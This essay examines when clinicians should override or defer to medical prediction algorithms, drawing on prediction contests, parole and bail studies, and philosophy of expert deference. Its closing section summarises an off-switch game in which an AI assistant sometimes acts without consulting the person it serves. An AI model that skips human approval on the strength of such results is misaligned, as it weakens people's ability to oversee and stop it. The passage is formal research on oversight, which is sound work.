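Overriding the algorithm becomes harder when doctors can't see which of their observations it has already taken into account. A doctor who notices that a patient is pale can see that a formula already accounts for this through the hemoglobin level. But if the woman with diabetes mentions that her mother and grandmother both developed diabetes young, her doctor can't tell from her genome how much that adds. The family history would normally suggest MODY, but the laboratory has already searched her DNA for the faults that usually cause it.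 To find out how much the history still matters, researchers would have to compare people with the same genetic results, with and without such a history, and see how many in each group had MODY.

Some broken-leg facts avoid this problem because they make the algorithm's data irrelevant. After a bone marrow transplant from another person, a patient's blood cells carry the donor's DNA. A genome sequenced from their blood would largely describe the donor, however many variants the algorithm used. A doctor who knew about the transplant would be right to reject the result, and both the transplant and its effect on the data would be about as certain as a hip cast. Laboratories ask about transplants for this reason, but the answer recorded on the form can be wrong.

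Manski's limits also apply to a genome algorithm if its predictions are calibrated. Researchers can again group patients by predicted risk instead of by identical data. If the algorithm predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 people and about 100 of them are sick, the earlier calculation works the same way whether the predictions came from two numbers or a million variants.

If genome data let the algorithm make sharper predictions, a doctor's cue can usually change them less. Suppose the new data move a patient from a group with a 10% risk to one with a 1% risk. If 20% of patients in each group have the cue, it could have raised the patient's risk to at most 50% before the new data, but only to 5% after. If 5% have it, the maximum falls from 100% to 20%. But if only one patient in 200 has it, that patient's risk could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

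## Whether a record could hold everything relevant: evidence from social prediction

A rare cue leaves so much room for doubt only because the algorithm doesn't receive it. A hospital could record more by filming every consultation, giving patients sensors to wear at home, and asking everyone about stairs, relatives and skipped injections. If it recorded enough, the doctor might have no extra information, which would remove one reason for leaving the final decision with the doctor.

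A genome is long but finite, and a laboratory can read almost all of it, although predictions based on it have the limits described earlier. Nobody could list all the relevant facts about a life. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) mention two kinds of fact that a prediction may lack. One is a genetic disposition, which they thought might be measurable later, and laboratories can now read the genes. The other is which old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of jail, which nobody can record before it happens.

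Social scientists have spent decades recording people's lives in detail, and two large contests have tested how well anyone can predict from the results.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Around 2000, researchers began following thousands of families with newborns in large US cities. They collected data at the birth and when the child was one, three, five, nine and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children. They also visited homes to measure the children, test their vocabulary and observe the neighborhood.

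*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest held in 2017, before outside researchers had access to the data from age 15. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades and grit, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

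The organizers compared each team's errors with those of somebody who guessed the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (the team's total squared error) / (the total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even 0.2 is a small improvement over guessing the average, because cutting the squared error by 20% cuts the typical error, which is its square root, by only about 11%.

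A formula with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome, or a similar measure, from when the child was nine. Many of the 160 teams did worse than this formula, although they had thousands more variables to choose from.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than even the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. The teams also made their largest errors on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. Averaging the predictions therefore helped little, and one team's technique can't easily explain the low scores.

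Someone who thinks a record could hold everything relevant could still reply that the contest had too little information about each family, or too few families. The organizers left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and about 2,100 families is a small number from which to learn the effects of 12,942 variables. Later research has examined both possibilities.

### Interviews with the families

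To find out what the data lacked, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) talked to 40 of the families, in 114 interviews with 73 people, for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many children whose grades at 15 had been far above or below the contest's best prediction. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction. Three of the children show different ways in which a prediction can fail.

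| Child | Predicted grades (from 1 to 4) | Actual grades | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbor got her ready for school every morning while her mother's life was unstable |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was much worse than the lowest answer on the survey, "not very close" |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games |

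The researchers could have asked about Lola's neighbor when Lola was nine and given Hennessey a more exact set of answers. But Charles moved to the basement after the last data that the contest allowed teams to use were collected. The worst event in another child's life also happened after that point, when Bella's father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school.

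People who already know how a childhood turned out can usually find a cause for it, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. The stories are therefore better evidence of how predictions can fail than of why a particular one did. Still, they didn't suggest a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. As in the broken-leg problem, the missing facts were rare, and a different one seemed to matter for each child. A landlord had built a gym in one boy's basement, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child.

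Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is everything on record about a person, and f(X) is the prediction, then:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first term on the right, "irreducible error", is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second, "learning error", is how far the prediction is from the true average for those people. Suppose 100 children have identical records, and half get a grade of 2 and half a grade of 4. The best single prediction is 3, which is wrong by 1 for every child, so the irreducible error is 1. If an algorithm has seen too few such children and predicts 2.5, its average squared error is 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

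The name "irreducible" can mislead, because the error is irreducible only for a given set of recorded facts. If all the children with grades of 4 had a helpful neighbor and none of the others did, asking about neighbors could eliminate the error.

But adding questions also makes learning harder. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions allow more combinations of answers than there are people alive, so almost everyone's record becomes unique, leaving no groups of people with identical records to average. Algorithms get around this by assuming that the facts combine in fairly simple ways, but that can still leave too much to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who narrows the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allows only pairs of them to interact. The algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 effects, and the contest supplied the grades of only 2,121 children.

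### Predicting births from a country's records

A Dutch contest called PreFer largely solved the problem of having data on too few people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

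Some of the models used government registers covering all 5.9 million residents in that age range. The registers had information on income, education, jobs, benefits, housing, neighborhoods and relatives, much of it going back to the mid-1990s. Other models used a survey, which had known outcomes for only 1,382 people but included questions about health, values, relationships and plans for children. The figures below show what the best model of each type would achieve with 1,000 people like those in its data.

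| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 150 | 220 |
| New parents the model found | 96 | 145 |
| New parents it missed | 54 | 75 |
| False alarms | About 78 | About 15 |

The organizers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of new parents a model found with the share of its positive predictions that were right, and has a maximum of 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. This comparison favors the survey model because births were more common among the people in the survey. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.63, with a plausible range of 0.56 to 0.69 because the sample was small. When the researchers tested both models on the same people from the survey, the register model's predictions had larger errors.

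The registers covered thousands of times as many people as the survey. When researchers trained the best register model on a sample about as small as the survey, it scored 0.50. Its score rose with more people, but hardly at all beyond about 100,000. More elaborate methods didn't help either. A language model adapted to the data scored 0.57, slightly less than a long-established method based on decision trees. The entries date from 2024, so newer models might do better, but the five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

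The survey's main advantage was that it included people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. A formula that used only those answers scored 0.64, about the same as predictions based on a quarter of a century of government records, though the two scores come from different groups of people. Only 38% of the survey models beat the formula. When the researchers removed the answers about intentions from two of the better models, the scores dropped substantially, and the other survey questions did not make up for the loss.

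This result supports both sides of the argument about complete recording. It shows that people can know important things that a huge record lacks. But the researchers learned this information by asking a question, and an algorithm could then use the answer.

### How much is chance

Even the best survey model missed a third of the new parents, and Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this was due to chance. They simulated people of different ages, with and without partners, who each had a fixed intention either to have a child or not to. Chance then determined whether a couple trying for a child conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy led to a birth, and whether contraception failed.

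A model given perfect information about everyone's age, partnership and intention was tested on a simulated group like the one in the survey. It scored 0.86 when the researchers attributed 17% of births to failed contraception, and 0.94 when they attributed 1%. The best real model scored only 0.76. Better data or methods might therefore still improve the predictions, but even a fully accurate record of those three facts could not make them perfect.

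The true limit could be higher or lower than these figures. Some of what the simulation treats as chance may depend on genes or on exposures that doctors could one day measure. The contest also left out health records and genetic data, so it doesn't show how well a fuller record would work. On the other hand, the simulated people never separated or changed their minds, but real people do. Of 337 women in the survey who had partners and said they didn't expect another child, 12 had one within three years.

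### What more data can cure

The two contests and the interviews point to several reasons why predictions fail, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

| Reason for failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact, or recorded it too coarsely | Lola's neighbor; Hennessey's relationship with her mother | More questions, or more exact ones |
| The fact arose after the prediction | The death of Bella's father | Predicting again after the event |
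| There were too few people for the number of facts | 500,500 effects and 2,121 children | More people, or fewer and better-chosen facts |
| People responded to the prediction | Applicants who gave up after seeing a cut-off score | Data on how people respond, as long as they keep responding in the same way |
| Chance | The month in which a couple conceives | Nothing, as far as anyone now knows |

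The remedies can work against each other. A hospital that recorded twice as many facts about each patient might predict less accurately unless it also had more patients or some way of knowing which facts to ignore.

The cut-off score comes from the University of Oregon's psychology department, which used a formula to screen applicants to its graduate program. Dawes and colleagues report that the department began telling potential applicants about the formula, the score below which they had no realistic chance of admission, and the odds at higher scores. The department received fewer application fees after that, presumably because people with low scores stopped applying. A model trained on earlier applicants would then have been applied to a different group.

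The same thing could happen with patients. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an elderly man will probably fall if he goes home, and his daughter moves in with him because of the prediction. If he doesn't fall, the prediction may still have been right when the algorithm made it. The hospital could train a new model on families who had heard such warnings, but that model would become less accurate if families began to take the warnings less seriously.

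### Allport's objection and Meehl's answer

The hope for a complete record rests on an idea that the psychologist Gordon Allport used in 1942 to attack statistical prediction, in a passage quoted by Recht. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes commit further crimes, Allport thought it was a mistake to conclude that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that person was certain either to offend again or to go straight, and if we knew all the causes in his case we could predict which, "barring environmental accidents".

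Allport wanted psychologists to study the individual instead of counting similar cases. But if knowing all the causes would allow perfect prediction, barring accidents, an algorithm given all of them should predict just as well. Neither the psychologist nor the algorithm ever has all the causes, and much would count as an accident, including the death of Bella's father and which friends a parolee meets on his first day out.

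Meehl agreed that every case is unique and that a clinician might notice something no formula included. But he argued that each of the clinician's predictions either comes true or doesn't, so somebody can count the correct ones and compare them with a formula's. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if patients were too different from one another for statistics to apply, a doctor couldn't learn anything from past patients either.

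An early study of parole shows how such a count works. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favorable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. These figures can't show whether the next man with four points will offend again. Allport would have said that the man's future was already settled, apart from accidents, but the parole board had to decide without knowing it.

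Burgess also checked the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When they judged that a man was likely to violate his parole, one was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. The formula, a simple count of points, was right 51% of the time, and it gave a prediction for every prisoner, whereas the psychiatrists could choose "uncertain". Whatever the psychiatrists understood about individual prisoners didn't make their predictions better than the formula's.

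### What people did with the extra information

Later studies similarly tested people who had more information than a formula. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers met prisoners who were up for parole, read their files and rated their risk of committing further crimes. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Dawes and colleagues report that about a quarter of the people released had failed on parole within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding.

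The interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to who failed on parole, with a highest correlation of 0.06. A formula using three facts from the file (the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is also weak. The comparison was slightly unfair to the interviewers, because some prisoners they considered most dangerous stayed in prison and couldn't fail on parole. But the board released about 85% of the prisoners, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious any new crimes would be, with a correlation of 0.27, but whether the person had used heroin predicted this better on its own, with a correlation of 0.45.

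Judges who set bail also see the person in front of them when they decide whether that person should wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were useful information. Lundberg and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that replacing judges with an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40% with no increase in crime.

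That estimate depends on assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. A judge may also have a goal that the algorithm's prediction doesn't cover, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Even comparing two judges is difficult, because the one who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them commit crimes, even if her judgment is poor. Researchers therefore have to compare a judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate to find out whether her overrides help.

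Social workers in a Colorado county seem to have used their extra information better. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a trial involving 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and investigated about 30%. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services. The algorithm did not receive the new allegation, which the workers heard in full.

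The teams could see the score for a randomly chosen group of families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other group. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also slightly lower, and the corresponding figure for that result was about 5%. The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not conclusive.

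The teams didn't achieve this by following the score, since they investigated about the same share of children as before and didn't investigate children with high scores more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching through the family's history, so they could think about what had changed. The meeting notes support this, because teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to things like who lived in the home. The workers may also have been judging whether a visit would help, while the algorithm predicted risk. A child at high risk may gain little from another visit if an investigator was there last month.

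Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The trial could not test this directly, because leaving the decision to the algorithm was neither legal nor practical. The workers' own judgment also had faults. Without the score, their investigation rate was 60 percentage points higher for low-risk Black children than for other low-risk children, while with it the two rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the workers' extra information is unlikely to explain the gap without the score.

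The social workers may have done better than the parole interviewers because they had a recent, specific allegation about the harm they were trying to prevent, while the interviewers had mainly the impression a prisoner made in a conversation. But the algorithm lacked the allegation only because the county didn't upload the text of new reports to the state's servers. If the county uploaded it, developers could add the allegation to the algorithm's inputs, and the workers would lose some of their advantage, though they might still be better at judging whether a visit would help.

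### From a tumor's type to life at home

Some medical predictions are more like predicting a child's grades than others. Lundberg and colleagues suggest two exceptions to their pessimism: predictions about the very near future, and predictions where a few measurements contain most of what matters, as when an outcome's past value predicts its next value well.

Identifying a brain tumor's type is easier still in one respect, because the tumor already has a type when the surgeon removes it, and later events cannot change the answer. Chance events shaped the tumor, but they have already happened and left traces that a laboratory can measure. The right extra data can therefore help a great deal, as the methylation patterns did.

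Predicting whether a patient in intensive care will die is harder. Much depends on the patient's current condition, which doctors can measure, but the patient may also catch an infection next week or respond unusually well to a drug. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which a version of the APACHE formula predicted less well than a critical-care doctor who had examined the patient, taken a history and read the test results. They suggest that the doctor may have noticed useful signs in person, and that a formula could include these signs once somebody recorded them.

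They add in a footnote that a newer version, APACHE-III, had since predicted which patients would survive to leave the hospital better than this kind of judgment did. This is consistent with the idea that better recording can remove a doctor's advantage, but doesn't prove it, because the newer formula may have improved for other reasons, such as being based on more patients. Deaths that follow a decision to stop life support also complicate any comparison between doctors' predictions and a formula's.

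Predicting whether a patient will manage at home is closer to what the two contests attempted. The answer depends on stairs, money, relatives, mood and luck over several months. The hospital models described earlier fit this pattern. They ranked patients better by risk of dying in the hospital than by risk of returning within 30 days, which depends partly on life outside the hospital. Other differences between the two outcomes could also explain the gap.

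A hospital could record some of what matters at home by asking about the stairs and how the patient expects to cope. The Dutch survey suggests that such questions may be more useful for prediction than a large amount of routine data, though researchers would have to check whether patients' expectations predict as well as people's intentions to have children did. However many questions the hospital asked in January, it would not learn that the neighbor who does the patient's shopping will move away in March.

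The doctor can't foresee the neighbor's move either. Facts that arise later are a reason to doubt everybody's prediction, and they give the doctor an advantage only if the doctor hears about them in time to act. A district nurse who visits in April will find out that the neighbor has gone, but the algorithm's prediction will still be based on data from January unless the nurse records the news and somebody runs the prediction again.

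The woman with diabetes needs predictions of both kinds. The cause of her diabetes already exists, and further tests may reveal it, so more data could leave her doctor with little to add to the diagnosis. Whether she would keep up daily injections for the next 40 years depends on jobs, relationships and illnesses that haven't happened yet. Her doctor will have to keep asking her about the injections, whoever makes the decision this year.

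## The argument that the better-informed party should decide

An algorithm that received enough test results might be better informed about the cause of the woman's diabetes than her doctor is. It seems natural to conclude that the algorithm should then make the final decision. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A decision should rest on all the relevant evidence.
2. The algorithm has relevant evidence that the clinician cannot examine.
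3. The algorithm is therefore better placed to weigh the evidence as a whole.
4. Whoever is better placed to weigh the evidence should decide.

The first two steps are nearly right. The third doesn't follow from them, because the clinician also has evidence and can use what a genome shows without reading the genome itself. The fourth may be right, depending on whether the doctor and the algorithm serve the same aims and how much information can pass between them.

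### Using all the evidence

Philosophers call the first step the principle of total evidence. Its justification is that a person who has another piece of evidence can ignore it, so having it shouldn't make her decisions worse on average, and will make them better if it sometimes gives her a good reason to choose differently. This assumes that she interprets the evidence correctly, which clinicians often fail to do when they override formulas. It also assumes that she can get the evidence without expense or delay, but a patient who is bleeding heavily may die while a laboratory sequences his genome.

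The principle that the better-informed party should decide doesn't favor the algorithm, because an algorithm that never receives the patient's account of a holiday leaves out relevant evidence, just as a doctor who ignores the genome does.

The second step is true of whole genomes, but the strength of evidence depends on how much it changes the odds, not on how much data it contains. A score based on a million variants might multiply the odds of a disease by 1.5, while an ordinary blood test might multiply them by 20. And when a search of the genome finds something a doctor can check, such as one suspicious variant, the doctor can examine the part of the genome that matters.

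### One patient, two pieces of evidence

Suppose 10% of people similar to a certain patient have a disease. His genome result multiplies his odds of having it by 6, and something his doctor learns at the bedside divides them by 4. Treatment helps a sick person three times as much as it harms a healthy one, so it is worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 25%. If the bedside finding lowers the odds by the same factor whatever the genome shows, these invented figures give the following risks.

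| Evidence used | Odds of disease | Risk | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 9 | 10% | No |
| Genome result only | 6 to 9 | 40% | Yes |
| Bedside finding only | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | No |
| Both | 6 to 36 | 14% | No |

An algorithm that had only the six billion letters of this patient's genome would make the mistake of treating the patient, because it would lack one relevant fact. A doctor who ignored the genome would greatly underestimate the risk but would correctly decide not to treat.

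The doctor can work out the correct figure of 14% from two things: the laboratory's estimate of 40%, which must be calibrated, and the knowledge that her finding divides the odds by 4. She doesn't have to read any of the genome.

### When the two pieces overlap

Now suppose the bedside finding is that both of the patient's parents lived past 85 without the disease. This is reassuring partly because he probably inherited few risky variants from them. But the genome result already reflects the variants he inherited, so a doctor who divides the odds by 4 counts some information twice. Among people with the same genome result, having healthy parents might lower the odds by only a third. The patient's risk would then be 31%, and he should have the treatment.

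The difference is easier to see with 1,000 people who all have a genome result of 40%.

| | Sick | Healthy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Those with the finding, if there is no overlap | 80 | 480 | 14% |
| Those with the finding, if there is partial overlap | 160 | 360 | 31% |

With no overlap, a doctor who withholds treatment from everyone with the finding spares 480 healthy people harm and denies 80 sick people a benefit. If each benefit counts as 3 and each harm as 1, her override produces a net gain of 240. With partial overlap, the same override spares 360 healthy people and denies 160 sick people the benefit, for a net loss of 120.

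She doesn't need to know the overlap exactly. A risk of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and a risk of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Her finding should therefore change the decision only if it at least halves the odds among people with the same genome result.

Access to the genome alone doesn't reveal how much it overlaps with other evidence, such as information about parents. An algorithm trained without that information can't determine how much reassurance the parents still provide once the variants are known. A doctor or algorithm combining the evidence needs data on people for whom researchers recorded both the genome and the other finding.

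### Giving the finding to the algorithm

If those data exist, the doctor could type the parents' history into the program, which would calculate the same 31% that she would reach with the right ratio. So either the laboratory can send her the ratio or she can give the program the history.

The program has an advantage, though, when people have the same genome result for different reasons. Suppose half of the 1,000 people inherited most of their risk. The other half owe theirs mainly to a new mutation that their parents didn't carry, so their parents' good health is no reassurance.

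| Source of the risk | Sick people with healthy parents | Healthy people with healthy parents | Risk with healthy parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inherited | 40 of 200 | 180 of 300 | 18% |
| New mutation | 120 of 200 | 180 of 300 | 40% |
| Everyone | 160 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 31% |

A doctor who sees only the 40% figure would treat all 520 people with healthy parents, because their average risk is 31%. A program with the genomes and the parents' histories could identify the 220 whose risk is 18% and leave them untreated. Not treating them would gain another 60 by the earlier count of benefits and harms.

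The laboratory could close this gap by also telling the doctor where the risk came from. But if the meaning of her findings depended on hundreds of details of the genome, no report could list them all in a form she could use. Such dependence would support the third step of the argument better than the size of the genome does. However, it would be a reason to give the algorithm the doctor's findings, not to let it decide without them. Nor would that reason apply to findings too rare for anyone to have measured their effect, or to findings the doctor can't put into words.

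### More evidence or better weighing

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) counts people who are "smarter and better informed than you" among the experts you should defer to. A source can have one of these advantages without the other. A witness to an accident has evidence that an engineer lacks, but the engineer may be better at working out what it shows.

Having more evidence and being better at weighing it call for different kinds of deference. If an expert only has more evidence, a listener can start from the expert's opinion and adjust it for any evidence the expert lacks. If the expert is better at weighing evidence, the listener should give the expert her own evidence and accept the opinion the expert forms with it. Medical algorithms differ in which advantage they have.

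| Algorithm | Does it have evidence the doctor lacks? | Is it better at weighing evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial formula of the kind Meehl studied | Usually not, and it often has less | Usually at least as good |
| Search for a single variant | Yes, until it names a variant that the doctor can test | Good at ranking thousands of variants; independent tests can settle whether it is right |
| Polygenic score | Yes, and the doctor can't take over the task | For the variants, if it is calibrated for people like the patient; it has no weights for bedside findings |
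| Brain tumor classifier | Yes, though further tests can supply some of it | For tumors that resemble its reference samples |

DeepRare's contest with five physicians was mainly a test of weighing, because both sides had the same evidence.

Meehl's results are a good reason to let a formula combine observations that somebody has entered, but they don't show that a formula accounts well for an observation it never received.

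### Adopting a prediction or adjusting it

Philosophers have proposed exact rules for how to respond to an expert's probability. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a person whose weather app unexpectedly reports a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. If she defers, she adopts the number as her own:

P(hurricane | the expert reports x) = x

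The standard Bayesian alternative treats the report as another piece of evidence. She starts with her own odds and multiplies them by how much likelier the expert would be to make this report if a hurricane were coming than if it were not:

new odds = old odds × P(report | hurricane) / P(report | no hurricane)

In the first medical example, where the doctor's and the laboratory's evidence don't overlap, these rules lead to opposite decisions. The doctor's finding has lowered her estimate to 2.7% when the laboratory reports 40%. If she defers, she adopts the 40% estimate and treats the patient. If she uses the report as evidence, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 36 by 6, which gives a probability of about 14%, and she doesn't treat.

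Roussos thinks the Bayesian rule is too demanding for real people. A Londoner who has never thought about hurricanes has no earlier estimate worth keeping, and she can't say how likely the app was to report exactly 30%. If she hears from several experts, she also has to judge how much their opinions depend on one another. Roussos is mainly concerned with policymakers who must rely on scientists in fields they don't know. A doctor is in much the same position when she considers what a million variants do, but not when she considers what she has learned from the patient.

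Roussos also connects deference with calibration, since a listener can reasonably expect a calibrated expert's next prediction to be as reliable as the earlier ones. But a prediction can be calibrated for a whole group and wrong for part of it. Among the 1,000 people with a genome result of 40%, if the genome result and the bedside finding don't overlap, the 560 with the finding have a risk of 14% and the other 440 have a risk of 73%. A doctor who knows which of these groups her patient is in has a good reason not to adopt the 40% figure unchanged.

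Some philosophers give experts more authority than this. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes the philosopher Keren's definition, in which an authority's statement gives listeners a reason to disregard other relevant evidence they may have. If an algorithm had that kind of authority, the doctor would have to set aside what she knew about the patient's parents. The total-evidence argument can't justify this unless the algorithm already has her information, because the argument's first step is that a decision must rest on all the relevant evidence.

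Meehl's case for restricting overrides gives a practical reason to ignore some evidence. If doctors usually adjust genome results badly, forbidding them to do so could prevent more mistakes than it caused. But this argument depends on doctors' past performance, not on the size of the genome.

### Relying on a result nobody can explain

In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis about deep learning, Mishra argues that a doctor can rely on a prediction even when nobody can explain how the algorithm reached it. Developers could restrict a model to steps that people can follow, but this may make it less accurate. Mishra cites a 2019 article by London on this trade-off and notes that other researchers dispute how often it occurs. Developers can also try to explain a model with a second program, but Mishra describes such explanations as in some sense "best guesses" about how the model works.

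According to Pozzi and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma suggested in 2021 that users can instead judge a system by signs of reliability outside the algorithm. A track record on similar patients is one example. Similarly, few doctors could explain how a laboratory machine measures hemoglobin, but they act on the result because somebody has tested the machine against samples with known values.

The decision is harder when the doctor has her own opinion. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a patient's skin cancer and are about equally confident. The dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reaches its results. Grote and Berens still thought that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm's developers had probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts.

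That reason concerns how well the algorithm weighs evidence. Pooling several experts' opinions can remove any one expert's inconsistencies, but it doesn't give the algorithm evidence missing from the images. The patient may have told the dermatologist that a mole has changed since the spring. If the experts all make the same mistake, an algorithm trained on their opinions will probably repeat it. The brain tumor researchers had a better test, because they could settle disagreements with further laboratory work.

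In 2021, Bjerring and Busch went further, arguing that a doctor with a duty to form accurate beliefs should align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They worried that this would conflict with patient-centered medicine, and allowed that practical know-how might excuse her for departing from the system's recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues object that this argument assumes from the start that the clinician's trained judgment is a lesser source of knowledge. They also think that researchers often overstate the accuracy of medical AI. That warning is fair for headlines, but it applies less to the tumor classifier, whose diagnosis prevailed in most of its disagreements with pathologists.

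Pozzi and colleagues prefer to treat an algorithm's output as one more piece of evidence, and illustrate this with an invented case. A 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. She sees that the patient is stable, and she knows the patient worries about bleeding after bad experiences with blood thinners.

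The program bases its advice on data from stable, generally healthy people, for whom the full dose worked best. This patient has bad kidneys and has bled before, so those results may not apply. Dr. Parker could find this out by asking which patients the developers had compared, even if she could never follow the program's calculations.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners instead. This could well be right, but a compromise between two recommended treatments isn't automatically best when the probability lies between two estimates. The full dose might still be better if her combined estimate of the danger from the clot were high enough, while even a short course might cause bleeding for too little benefit if the estimate were low.

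They also reject a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that a second doctor should give an opinion whenever an AI system contradicts the first. A patient with a clot in the lung may not be able to wait for one. And if a doctor who agrees with the program never needs a second opinion, nobody rechecks the cases in which both are wrong. Pozzi and colleagues mention that Rosenbacke and others call this "false confirmation". It is most likely when the doctor and the program rely on the same misleading evidence, because their agreement then provides little more support than one opinion would.

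Pozzi and colleagues don't want a standard protocol for every disagreement, because disagreements can arise from different evidence, different weights or different values. They criticize guidelines that let humans overrule AI but don't specify when. They advise taking the AI's output into account, but they don't say how much it should count either. For a prediction, the odds calculation can determine how much, if somebody has measured the overlap.

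That calculation also shows when explanations would help. A track record can justify believing that 40% of people with a given genome result have the disease, but the doctor can't learn from it how to adjust that figure for something she has noticed. To do that, she needs to know what information went into the prediction and, ideally, whether the patient's risk comes from inherited variants or from a new mutation. Mishra may therefore be right that she can accept an unexplained prediction when she has nothing to add to it. Otherwise, knowing which data the algorithm used is more useful to her than an account of every step in its calculation.

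### Deferring on one question

The fourth step of the argument infers that the party better placed to decide should be in charge. Dorst and colleagues offer a theory that closely connects the two. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision by the expert's opinions instead of your own, which they compare to giving the expert power of attorney. They prove that deference in this sense is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

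You can defer to someone on some questions without deferring on all of them. You might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. If you defer about the weather, you should be willing to let the forecaster's opinions settle any decision whose outcome depends only on the weather. Similarly, a doctor might defer to an algorithm about whether her patient has a disease. But the result of treating him also depends on side effects and on what he wants from treatment, so her deference about the disease doesn't extend to the final decision.

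A source can also be informative without being fit to decide. In a simplified case that Dorst and colleagues discuss, one of two possibilities is true, and the expert always gives an 80% probability to the false one. Somebody who thinks the two are equally likely would rather decide for herself than let this expert decide. But if she could see the expert's probabilities, she would know which possibility is true, because it is always the one the expert considers less likely.

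A genetic score can be consistently wrong for people of some ancestries. Suppose it gives some members of one group a 40% chance of having a disease, but only 15% of them have it. If the threshold for treatment is 25%, a doctor who knows about the error won't treat a patient when the score is the only evidence. An algorithm that makes the final decision without correcting the error would treat him.

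### A game in which both sides have private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically when an AI assistant should consult a person. It adapts an earlier game about whether AI systems would let people switch them off. In the earlier game, the person knew everything the assistant knew, so the assistant never had a reason to avoid being switched off. In the new version, each side has information that the other lacks.

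In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
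| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The assistant can run the code at once, drop the plan, or ask the person, who then permits or forbids it. Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to permit the code on version 2.0 and forbid it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

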